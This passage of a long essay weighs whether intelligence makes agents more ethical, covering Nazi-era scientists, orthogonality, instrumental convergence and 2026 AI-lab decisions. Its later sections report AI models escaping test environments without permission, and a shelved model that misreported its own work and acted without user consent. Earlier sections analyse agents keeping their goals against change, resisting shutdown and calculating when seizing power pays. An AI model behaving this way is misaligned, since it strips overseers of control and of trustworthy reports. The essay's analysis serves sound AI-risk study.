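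The scientists who could have prospered under Hitler are a better test, and their record is mixed. Max von Laue defended Einstein in public and stayed in Germany as an opponent of the regime. The pharmacologist Otto Krayer refused a professorship because the government had taken it from a Jewish colleague. Most of their colleagues kept quiet and went on with their work.

Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about Soares's book, describes the human version of the orthogonality thesis as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. The evidence on educated Germans weakens his case against this belief. About 45 percent of German physicians joined the Nazi party, compared with roughly a tenth of the population. Eight of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. So many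 physicians and officials may have joined because they had careers to protect, but that also suggests education did little to counter the temptation.

World War II is also a poor test of whether more intelligent agents are more ethical. The Soviet army, which did most of the fighting against Germany, served Stalin, and Andrei Sakharov and other brilliant physicists later built nuclear weapons for him.

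Aaronson also argues that if knowledge merely helped people get what they already wanted, we should prefer that anyone with bad values stay ignorant. He accepts this conclusion for A. Q. Khan, who helped several countries toward nuclear weapons, but he thinks education has generally improved people's goals too, and that it helped to end slavery and emancipate women. That is plausible, but education may change people by teaching them about strangers and their suffering, which works only on people who are already capable of some sympathy.

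### The defendants at Nuremberg

In 1945 the American prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. Their average IQ was 128, which is higher than about 97 percent of people. These are some of the scores:

| Defendant | Position | IQ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Head of the central bank | 143 | Acquitted |
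| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Hanged |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Suicide before execution |
| Hans Frank | Ruler of occupied Poland | 130 | Hanged |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years in prison |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Head of the security police | 113 | Hanged |
| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 | Hanged |

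High intelligence does not guarantee decency. Seyss-Inquart's IQ score puts him in roughly the top 0.3 percent of people, yet more than 100,000 Dutch Jews died as a result of deportations under his rule.

But we can't tell from the scores whether intelligence made Germans more or less likely to become Nazis. Gilbert tested men who had risen to the top of a large state, and he pointed out that successful people in any field, including crime, tend to be above average. Ministers in a democracy might well have scored the same. To find out whether intelligence protected people, he would have had to compare the scores of Nazis and anti-Nazis from similar backgrounds. The test was also a German adaptation of an American one, and Gilbert adjusted the scores for age, which favored the older men.

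Even Schacht was not the intellectual equal of the physicists Aaronson has in mind, so Aaronson could accept all of Gilbert's scores and still hold that the very greatest minds are different. Lenard and Stark are better evidence against that view.

### Whether the strong include the weak

McCluskey finds Sumner's trend less comforting than it sounds because it combines two predictions. The first is that those who dominate the world will cooperate with one another, partly because their ethics will be at least as advanced as ours, and he gives this a probability of more than 90 percent. The second is that they will also cooperate with us, and he is much less sure of this.

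The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why one of the two predictions can hold when the other fails. In the Warwick experiments, cooperating was worthwhile if the chance of another round was at least 0.08, because a player who cheated earned 50 points instead of 48 in that round but only 25 in each later one. If one player were so much stronger that the other could do little to hurt it, the stronger player would do nearly as well after cooperation broke down as before.

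| Stronger player's points per round after a breakdown | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 |
| 45 | 0.40 |
| 47 | 0.67 |
| 48 or more | No chance is high enough |

The stronger player may cooperate perfectly with its equals, but it treats the weaker player differently because the weaker player no longer affects its interests.

Economists can reply that the weak usually have something to trade. Even if one country is better at making everything, both gain when each concentrates on what it does comparatively well. But the gains may not be enough to live on. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart after the tractor arrived, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

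If the strong don't benefit from cooperating with the weak, the weak must rely on the strong caring about their welfare. The moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people think they ought to consider, has widened to include foreigners, former slaves and, to some extent, animals. McCluskey points out that we judge this change by our own current standards. Life expectancy is a fairly objective measure of progress, but a list of the groups we have come to care about would look just as impressive if we were following a fashion.

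McCluskey's main example is the farmed chicken. People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them raised on factory farms. It seems to McCluskey that most people already know about the ethical concerns and respond mainly to price, so more insight would not help the chickens much. He suspects that greater wealth helps slightly. The European Union, for example, has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012. But people also eat more chicken as they get richer.

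A wealthy AI civilization could look after humanity for a tiny fraction of its income, so the expense might not deter it. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, answers this argument with a fable about birds who feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. One bird is sure that rich aliens would spare a little for correct nests, since it would take so little of their wealth. The other replies that the aliens wouldn't care about correct nests at all. People do care slightly about chickens, so richer people can afford to act on that concern. The dispute is over whether an AI would care even slightly about people.

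The writer Gwern Branwen denies that the moral circle has consistently widened. In his essay *The Narrowing Circle*, he argues that people who describe moral progress as an expanding circle overlook the beings we have dropped from it. Ancient people had duties to gods, ancestors and graves that most modern people do not recognize. Gwern also says modern societies treat prisoners and fetuses as mattering less.

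The gods are an awkward example for him because, if they don't exist, people who stopped sacrificing to them corrected a mistake, as Sumner would expect of better reasoners. A weaker version of his argument against Sumner still holds, since an AI might decide that some human interest we care deeply about also rests on a mistake. Prisoners are harder for Sumner to explain, because the share of Americans in state and federal prisons rose about fivefold between the early 1970s and 2008, while average intelligence test scores were still rising.

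McCluskey adds that children have lost much of their freedom to wander during his lifetime. Parents who love them keep them safe, a little like zoo animals, and he can easily imagine an AI treating people that way. So people could remain inside the moral circle and still lose freedom they value greatly.

### Possible, likely and independent

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by arguing that intelligence need not give an agent any particular goal. If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, no amount of knowledge will give an agent a goal. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. An artificial mind might also lack the loyalty, resentment and concern for reputation that evolution gave to social animals.

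*Orthogonality* gives a simpler argument, using the example of someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person can work out how to make as many cubes as possible and won't give up because the work is boring. Another mind could make the same calculations but have them connected directly to its actions, so that it made cubes for no further reason. It might answer every question on an ethics exam correctly without using the answers to decide what to do. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defines a strong form of the thesis, which holds that creating such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing its goal.

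Aaronson admits that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible, but denies that it would be easy to create. He compares it to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science and now cares mostly about heroin. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" because orthogonal lines meet at 90 degrees and he thinks the true angle is a bit smaller.

The joke can be made precise, because statisticians can represent two traits as arrows, with the cosine of the angle between them equal to the correlation. A correlation of 0 is a right angle. Among people, the angles between intelligence and the traits measured are pretty large. The correlations between intelligence and the four measures of wisdom range from −0.15 to 0.22, which correspond to angles from 99 down to 77 degrees. The angle between intelligence and agreeableness is just over 90 degrees.

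*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that debates like this one confuse three claims: that a very intelligent agent could have terrible goals, that this is reasonably likely, and that an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. Bostrom's arguments support only the first. In the essay's poll of 16 people who follow these debates, 14 took the orthogonality thesis to mean that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another poll with different wording, most respondents chose the first claim.

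Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis at greater length. He points out that anyone who denies it must think there are goals nobody could give a superintelligence, even someone who shared those goals and knew how to build one. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence guarantees decency, but it doesn't show how often intelligent agents will be decent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that most AI developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, so intelligence and compatible goals could be strongly correlated in practice. It also suggests that an AI might be unable to model social behavior well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

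Aaronson has become less confident. When he wrote the earlier essay, he gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction. Before the debate with Soares, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals would be orthogonal to its abilities in a way that matters. He also wrote that governments should be more cautious.

### Whether an agent would revise its own goals

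The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to decide that its goals are wrong, as people sometimes do. They accuse those who fear AI of using two notions of intelligence. In their view, the prediction that AI will surpass us refers to general intelligence of the human kind, which includes thinking about what to aim for, but the claim that AI could have any goal refers only to skill at choosing means. They argue that a machine that could do everything people can do could also ask whether a goal such as making paperclips is worth pursuing.

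Dung accepts that an intelligent agent could ask this question and even answer it correctly, but he argues that it would usually have no reason to act on the answer. Suppose the agent's only final goal is *G*, which has nothing to do with morality. It judges every option, including changing its goal, by how well that option serves *G*. If it gave up *G*, it would stop working for *G*, so it would judge the change to be bad. Dung compares the agent to a football player who wants his team to win and refuses a pill that would make him support the other side, because taking it would make his team less likely to win.

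He says "in most situations" because there are exceptions, some of which Bostrom discusses. If others can see an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing those goals. Someone who really values keeping promises gets better partners than someone who keeps them only when doing so is useful. So intelligence could lead a selfish agent to make itself more trustworthy, provided its partners can verify the change and are strong enough to be worth cooperating with.

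Dung's reply is convincing for an agent with a single goal. But people have many conflicting goals, and moral arguments usually work by appealing to one against another. Abolitionists, for example, could appeal to slaveholders who already believed that all men were brothers. Aaronson suspects that AIs will be more like us, with partial or malleable goals, and that the pursuit of wisdom might be among them. If so, they could reason their way to better goals, but only because they already had other goals to which a moral argument could appeal. They might also reason their way to worse goals, as Sakharov did for a time when he persuaded himself that Stalin's bomb was indispensable.

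### If there are moral facts

Some philosophers think there is more for an intelligent agent to discover. Their argument combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate:

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it.
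4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to act morally.

One argument that more intelligent agents would be more ethical starts from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and adds that intelligence helps agents discover those facts. Moral realism is a respectable starting point, since 62 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward it in a 2020 survey. The second step is less secure, because experiments eventually contradict a false scientific theory, but nothing similar may ever contradict a moral outlook that is cruel but consistent.

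Psychopaths are the usual counterexample to the third step. In a 2013 experiment, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of people being hurt or comforted. Their brains responded less than other people's, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to empathize. This suggests that they can feel for others but usually aren't inclined to.

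An internalist can answer that psychopaths know only that other people call cruelty wrong and don't judge it wrong themselves. This reply preserves the third step but makes the conclusion much less useful, because a superintelligence could then know everything about what people call wrong, predict our reactions perfectly, and never make a moral judgment of its own. If internalism is true only because we refuse to count unmotivated agents as making moral judgments, we can't use it to predict whether an AI will be motivated. Even a real moral judgment may motivate an agent too weakly to outweigh its other desires.

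The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency alone. He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so consistency requires it to grant the same right to all other agents. Many philosophers reject the step from needing something to having a right to it. A wolf, for example, can need a sheep without thinking it is entitled to one.

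A realist can also accept the orthogonality thesis. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom agrees that the man may be missing something, but points out that he could still be extremely good at choosing means to his ends, and so be very intelligent while badly lacking in wisdom.

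Even if the argument from moral facts succeeded, we might not be safe. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might still make humanity extinct if that turned out to be the best thing to do. Similarly, humans who discovered the moral truth might still be a danger to chickens if the truth were that chickens do not matter morally.

### Power and cooperation as means

The instrumental convergence thesis seems to make the outlook worse, since it implies that agents with harmless goals would still want power. The simplest argument for it supposes that an agent could end up in any one of 100 situations, only one of which involves being switched off, and that its goal is equally likely to make any of them its favorite. In 99 cases out of 100, the agent will want to stay on, whatever it plans to do afterward. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many environments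 the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open.

Recent critics partly accept the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, but think the arguments for it prove less than people suppose. In 2024, J. Dmitri Gallow analyzed agents with randomly chosen desires and found that rational choice favors keeping one's present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no similar tendency toward acquiring resources or self-preservation. Christian Tarsney objects that we often cannot say which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A large army, for example, doesn't help someone who wants to prove theorems in peace. But he thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting almost absolute power.

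David Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob shows why the odds of success matter. Suppose an agent gets 90 percent of what it wants by obeying the law, while seizing power would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Seizing power is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. Hardly any bank robber has such a chance, so Thorstad's restraint needs no moral explanation. A far more capable agent might have a 95 percent chance, which would make seizing power worthwhile by the same reasoning.

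Greater intelligence has two opposite effects on risky power-seeking. It helps people judge their odds of success, which prevents foolish attempts. Roughly half of the coups attempted since 1950 have failed, often with severe consequences for the plotters, and better judges would not have tried some of them. But intelligence also improves the odds of success, which makes more attempts worth the risk. Better judgment may matter more among people of roughly equal ability, because their rivals are getting smarter too, but better odds probably matter more for one agent far ahead of everyone else.

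The threshold also depends on how well the agent does without power. An agent that already gets 99 percent of what it wants needs a chance of success above 99 percent, whereas one that gets only 10 percent would try with an 11 percent chance. Giving capable agents a good life within the rules can therefore restrain them, if their goals can be satisfied. It would not restrain an agent that wants as many titanium cubes as possible, because that agent will always have far fewer than it could have.

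A good reputation, reliable partners and courts that enforce contracts are useful for almost any goal, just as power is. The reasoning that predicts power-seeking therefore also predicts the cooperation that McCluskey rates as more than 90 percent likely. Whether an intelligent agent seeks power or cooperates should depend on how strong it is compared with the others. The data on crime and cooperation fit this, but they come from people who all had to live among equals.

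### What people expect of intelligent machines

People who have never heard of these arguments also tend to expect more intelligent agents to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in all. In one, 695 people in Britain read that experts had found either a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when described as highly intelligent.

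In another study, 739 people read about either a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI, who started with a very low level of one of the traits. They then learned that a breakthrough had raised it enormously, through a pill for Tom and progress in machine learning for OmegaAI. When the trait was intelligence, people raised their ratings of OmegaAI's morality by about 0.9 points more than Tom's on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the more intelligent AI more, but thought the more intelligent Tom was more dangerous than before. They seem to have been warier of high intelligence in a person than in an AI.

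Participants might have meant only that a clever AI would know more about right and wrong, which is reasonable. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told people to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and asked separately about moral knowledge and moral motivation. People still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. When one study raised the agent's intelligence partway through, expected moral motivation again increased more for the AI. Expected moral motivation predicted trust in the agent more strongly than expected moral knowledge did.

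These results don't prove that the participants were wrong. They may have assumed that anyone able to build such an intelligent AI would also have taken care to make it safe, which is often a fair guess today. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they attribute largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. An equally capable AI behaves worse if it hasn't had this training or if someone has altered it to remove the training's effects.

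## Proposals to make people more intelligent, and the conduct of AI developers

Philosophers have argued since 2008 about whether an intelligence pill like the one in Myers and Everett's study would be a good idea. Supporters of human intelligence amplification (HIA) hope, among other things, that more intelligent people would refuse to build dangerous AI. Nobody has yet carried out HIA, but AI companies already employ very able people who say their work could kill everyone, so their conduct in 2026 is a partial test of that hope.

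### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started the debate with *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). They pointed out that doing great harm is easier than doing great good. Most drivers could kill several people on the way to work by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many. Cleverer scientists would make discoveries faster, including ones about weapons, and more people would be able to use those discoveries. They concluded that raising intelligence is dangerous until someone finds a way to strengthen moral concern as well.

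They accepted that very few people want to cause mass death, but in a population of billions very few can be enough. If designing a certain weapon takes an IQ above 145, and one person in ten million would want to use it, then a world of 8 billion has 800 willing people. If their IQs follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, only about one of the 800 is intelligent enough to design it.

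| Rise in everyone's IQ | Share of people above 145 | Willing people above 145 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1 |
| 15 points | 2.3% | 18 |
| 30 points | 16% | 127 |

After a 15-point rise, a moral treatment would have to change the minds of about 94 percent of the willing people to bring the danger back to its original level. The same rise would also produce 17 times as many people able to design a vaccine or a detector, so the world might still be safer overall, depending on whether many defenders can undo what one attacker does.

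Persson and Savulescu thought evolution had left people with too little moral concern. Our ancestors lived in small groups, so we care most about people near us and about the near future, and a thousand deaths do not upset us a thousand times as much as one. They thought altruism and the sense of fairness were partly biological, so drugs or genetic changes could in principle strengthen them. If a treatment ever proved safe, they wanted it to be compulsory, like schooling.

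The philosopher John Harris answered Persson and Savulescu in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He argued that some of our worst attitudes, such as racism, rest largely on false beliefs, which reasoning and education are best at correcting. Making people better at reasoning would therefore, he thought, be a moral improvement in itself. He also objected that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy the freedom that gives good conduct its value, and he quoted John Milton's line that God made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu replied that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, and that someone can know what is right and still not do it.

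The evidence on living people mostly supports Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis. Racism may often rest on mistakes, but agreeableness, which includes compassion, has about zero correlation with intelligence. The evidence for their remedy is much weaker. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of an antidepressant made volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several others in imagined dilemmas. Harris and Sarah Chan questioned whether that was a moral improvement, since more people would die. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that the hormone oxytocin, which other researchers had linked to trust, led Dutch men to favor their own group.

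A compulsory program would also give some people the power to choose which feelings to strengthen in everyone else, and they would have to choose before taking the treatment themselves.

### The reversal test and the case for amplification

tsvibt, whose name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, works on HIA himself. He has in mind large increases, of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, and he wants them to be available to everyone. The method he considers most promising is reprogenetics, which would let parents choose some of the genes of their future children.

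tsvibt's quickest argument uses the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised in 2006 to expose a bias toward the status quo. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering a quantity must think its present level is the best one, and should explain why. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be ideal, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

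The logic is sound for small changes. If risk varies smoothly with intelligence and a small decrease in intelligence would raise it, then a small increase would lower it, unless risk is already at its lowest point. But a rise of 50 points is too large for this argument to cover. The premise that a small decrease would raise risk is also open to doubt. If AI research depends on rare ideas from extremely able people, while regulation depends mostly on patience and legwork, then a slightly less intelligent humanity would invent dangerous AI later and regulate it about as fast as before.

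tsvibt supplies another answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, including whatever ability they have to restrain dangerous research. A rapid change in either direction could disrupt them, in which case the present level really would be special.

He next argues that more human talent would reduce the temptation to gamble on AI. People want artificial general intelligence for the cures, inventions and cheap goods it might bring. If millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing aging, there would be less reason to take the risk, and companies would find it harder to justify. This is plausible for people who want AI for its benefits to humanity, but it applies much less to a company that wants to own the technology, or a government that fears another government will have it first.

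tsvibt also starts from the observation that it is easier to harm than to help, and draws the opposite conclusion from Persson and Savulescu. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Since good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, he reasons, extra brainpower should help the good ones more. He thinks this applies especially to problems that people must solve correctly at the first attempt, because they can't learn from a mistake that kills them.

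Which conclusion is right depends on whether people can already easily cause the harm. Almost anyone can misuse a knife, so greater intelligence makes knives little more dangerous while greatly improving surgery. But nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium, and most people could not make any biological weapon. With technologies like these, greater intelligence could enable people to cause harm before they found a remedy.

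### Faster research and overconfidence

tsvibt wrote his second essay to test his own view, and he does not believe many of the objections in it, though some give him real pause. The most serious one concerns speed. He distinguishes research that enlarges existing AI systems, which needs huge data centers, from research into fundamentally new ideas, which people can do with ordinary computers. HIA would speed up the search for new ideas most, and governments would find that research hardest to detect. Large companies would still benefit, because they have the money to recruit amplified people.

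Regulation would speed up much less. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but politicians need time to absorb it and negotiate. Research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to want what their makers intend, would speed up, but that might not be enough. Here is an invented example in which amplified researchers double the pace of all technical work:

| | Time needed without HIA | Time needed with HIA |
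|---|---|---|
| Building artificial general intelligence | 20 years | 10 years |
| Solving alignment | 40 years | 20 years |
| Agreeing on a worldwide ban | 15 years | 15 years |

Without HIA, the ban arrives five years before the AI, but with HIA, the AI arrives five years before the ban and ten years before anyone knows how to align it. Optimists can answer that amplified people might decline to work on building AI, in which case the time in the first row would not shrink to ten years. The argument about speed therefore depends on what very able people choose to do.

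tsvibt worries partly that people with amplified intelligence might choose badly because they trust themselves too much. Someone who has always been the cleverest person in the room may conclude that they can handle dangers that others could not, or that rules don't apply to them. The first people to use a controversial technology on themselves or their children may also already be unusually reckless. If amplified people formed a close community, they might share the same mistakes and check one another less, and so lose much of the benefit of pooling their judgments.

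They might also become more capable without becoming wiser. tsvibt imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. Little would go wrong if the child also gained an adult's self-control, but strength alone would be disastrous. The comparison fits the available evidence, since wisdom is only weakly related to intelligence and self-control is hardly related to it. In the first essay, tsvibt answers that judgment is also a difficult mental task, and that working out how to make a society wiser will take a lot of brainpower. That may be true in the long run, but it assumes that people would become wiser before their new capabilities did serious harm.

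Commenters on *New cause area* (2026), tsvibt's appeal for support on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised other dangers. One feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans, who would still have tribal loyalties and biases, and suggested that charities offer free intelligence upgrades only to people who also accept a moral upgrade. This is a voluntary version of Persson and Savulescu's proposal, but the people most feared could pay for their own intelligence upgrade and skip the moral one. Another predicted that if one country amplified its children's intelligence and its neighbor refused, the first would come to despise the second. Others objected to the whole subject because it is close to eugenics. tsvibt replied that the children would vary too much to form a distinct class, and that cheap, legal access for everyone would help prevent one from forming.

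### People with ordinary emotions

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommends making people more intelligent mainly as a way to solve alignment. The hope is for people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, who would notice when they were rationalizing and would stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. Such people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so we could understand them far better than we could understand an AI.

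That is probably right for modest increases in intelligence, but people with ordinary emotions have made very different decisions about dangerous technology. Einstein spoke out against the hydrogen bomb, and von Neumann supported it.

The supplement treats the risk of a power grab as serious but manageable if the amplified people are "visibly altruistic" at the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. Requiring people to be altruistic before their intelligence is raised is a large concession to Persson and Savulescu. The conditions also fit badly with tsvibt's plan to offer HIA to everybody, which rules out selecting only altruistic people.

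Timing is another difficulty. tsvibt guesses that scientists might develop a strong form of reprogenetics in five or ten years with $200 million to $1 billion, but the children would then have to grow up. He argues that having amplified adults in 40 years instead of 50 would still lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. The supplement states that HIA cannot win a race against AI companies, and that governments would first have to shut down the most advanced AI development.

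One reader of tsvibt's second essay thought today's most intelligent people were evidence against the plan. The reader estimated that about 7.5 million people have IQs above 145, and said that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. The reader inferred that the ability to see what matters most and act on it has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

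The inference is hasty, because almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk. If 2,000 people did, and half of them had IQs above 145, then people above that level would be about a thousand times as likely as others to work on it, yet 99.99 percent of them would still be doing something else. Some of them may also have considered the arguments and disagreed. The reader's practical point still holds, because even a very strong link between intelligence and concern could leave most amplified people working on whatever interested them or paid best. tsvibt replied that he was still thinking about this point, and that it might mean improving traits other than intelligence is important too.

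### Seeing the danger in 2026

Many people who build AI do see a danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

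Others give similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Elon Musk up to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These numbers are judgments about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record, but they do show that all three men are still concerned.

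Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He still has shares in OpenAI, but the timing of his departure makes it hard to believe that he is exaggerating the danger to make AI products sound powerful, as critics suspect companies of doing. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried a company under pressure would cut corners later.

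The hope that intelligence brings awareness of danger is therefore fairly well supported here. But in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. Although he was one of the field's founders, he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out, when the danger no longer seemed far away. His account fits tsvibt's view that self-deception gets harder as a threat becomes concrete.

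### Slowing down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had more than 1,300 signatures by September. Amodei signed it, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but the statement did not commit any company to using them.

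The companies did delay some work that summer, after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. PBS reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

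OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, only 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against misuse, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, mention concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misbehavior.

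On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that AI agents might take over the internet, possibly within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the essay was a bid for favorable regulation.

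Sixteen days later OpenAI did something close to what Sacks had asked and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026).

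This was real restraint, but it was also partly in OpenAI's interest, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI had already built the model and was deciding whether to sell it. On 28 August the company had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. It released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

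The other change is outside inspection. Amodei had proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. In October, Anthropic gave such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Evaluators can tell the public about a danger but cannot stop the work.

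### Why the developers have not stopped

None of the four companies whose leaders endorsed a slower pace has announced that it will stop. Their staff most often say that somebody less careful would take their place. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so they should get there first.

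Each company's belief that it is the safest developer can keep all of them building AI even if none is greedy, though at most one can be right. For example, three companies might each put the risk of extinction at 10 percent if they build the most advanced AI first, 15 percent if a rival does, and 5 percent if all three slow down together. Each would prefer the joint slowdown, but none will stop alone because each expects that to raise the risk from 10 percent to 15.

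A company that noticed its rivals reasoning in the same way would have reason to doubt its own estimate. Coxon thought that Anthropic's fears of OpenAI and China were sometimes excessive and helped justify pushing ahead. The studies of biased reasoning give no reason to expect intelligence alone to correct this.

In his essay, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by themselves only for as long as their lead over China, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead were eight months, they could delay by eight months in total, and any further delay would need China's agreement. Sacks thinks slowing down just lets adversaries catch up. They disagree less than it sounds, since both want to avoid a Chinese lead, but Amodei wants to use the American lead to work on safety and to negotiate with China as well.

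Developers also hope that more powerful AI will help make later AI safe. Pachocki defended this idea in September, but also called it risky to race toward self-improving systems and favored binding rules on all companies. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that an AI able to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people could not tell whether its solution was right. Company executives reply that more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception because it was more capable than its predecessor but less honest.

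AI developers also face financial pressure. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI had been hoping for more than $1 trillion. This pressure affects even people who don't care about getting rich, because a company that falls behind loses the customers and investors who also pay for its safety research.

All this counts against tsvibt's expectation that research leaders would stop if they understood what they were building. He can fairly reply that they do not yet understand it. He thinks such AI would kill everyone, whereas someone who puts the chance of that at 10 or 25 percent still sees a good chance of enormous benefits. More intelligent leaders would presumably judge the risk more accurately, but they would stop only if it was high enough, and perhaps only if they expected their rivals to stop too.

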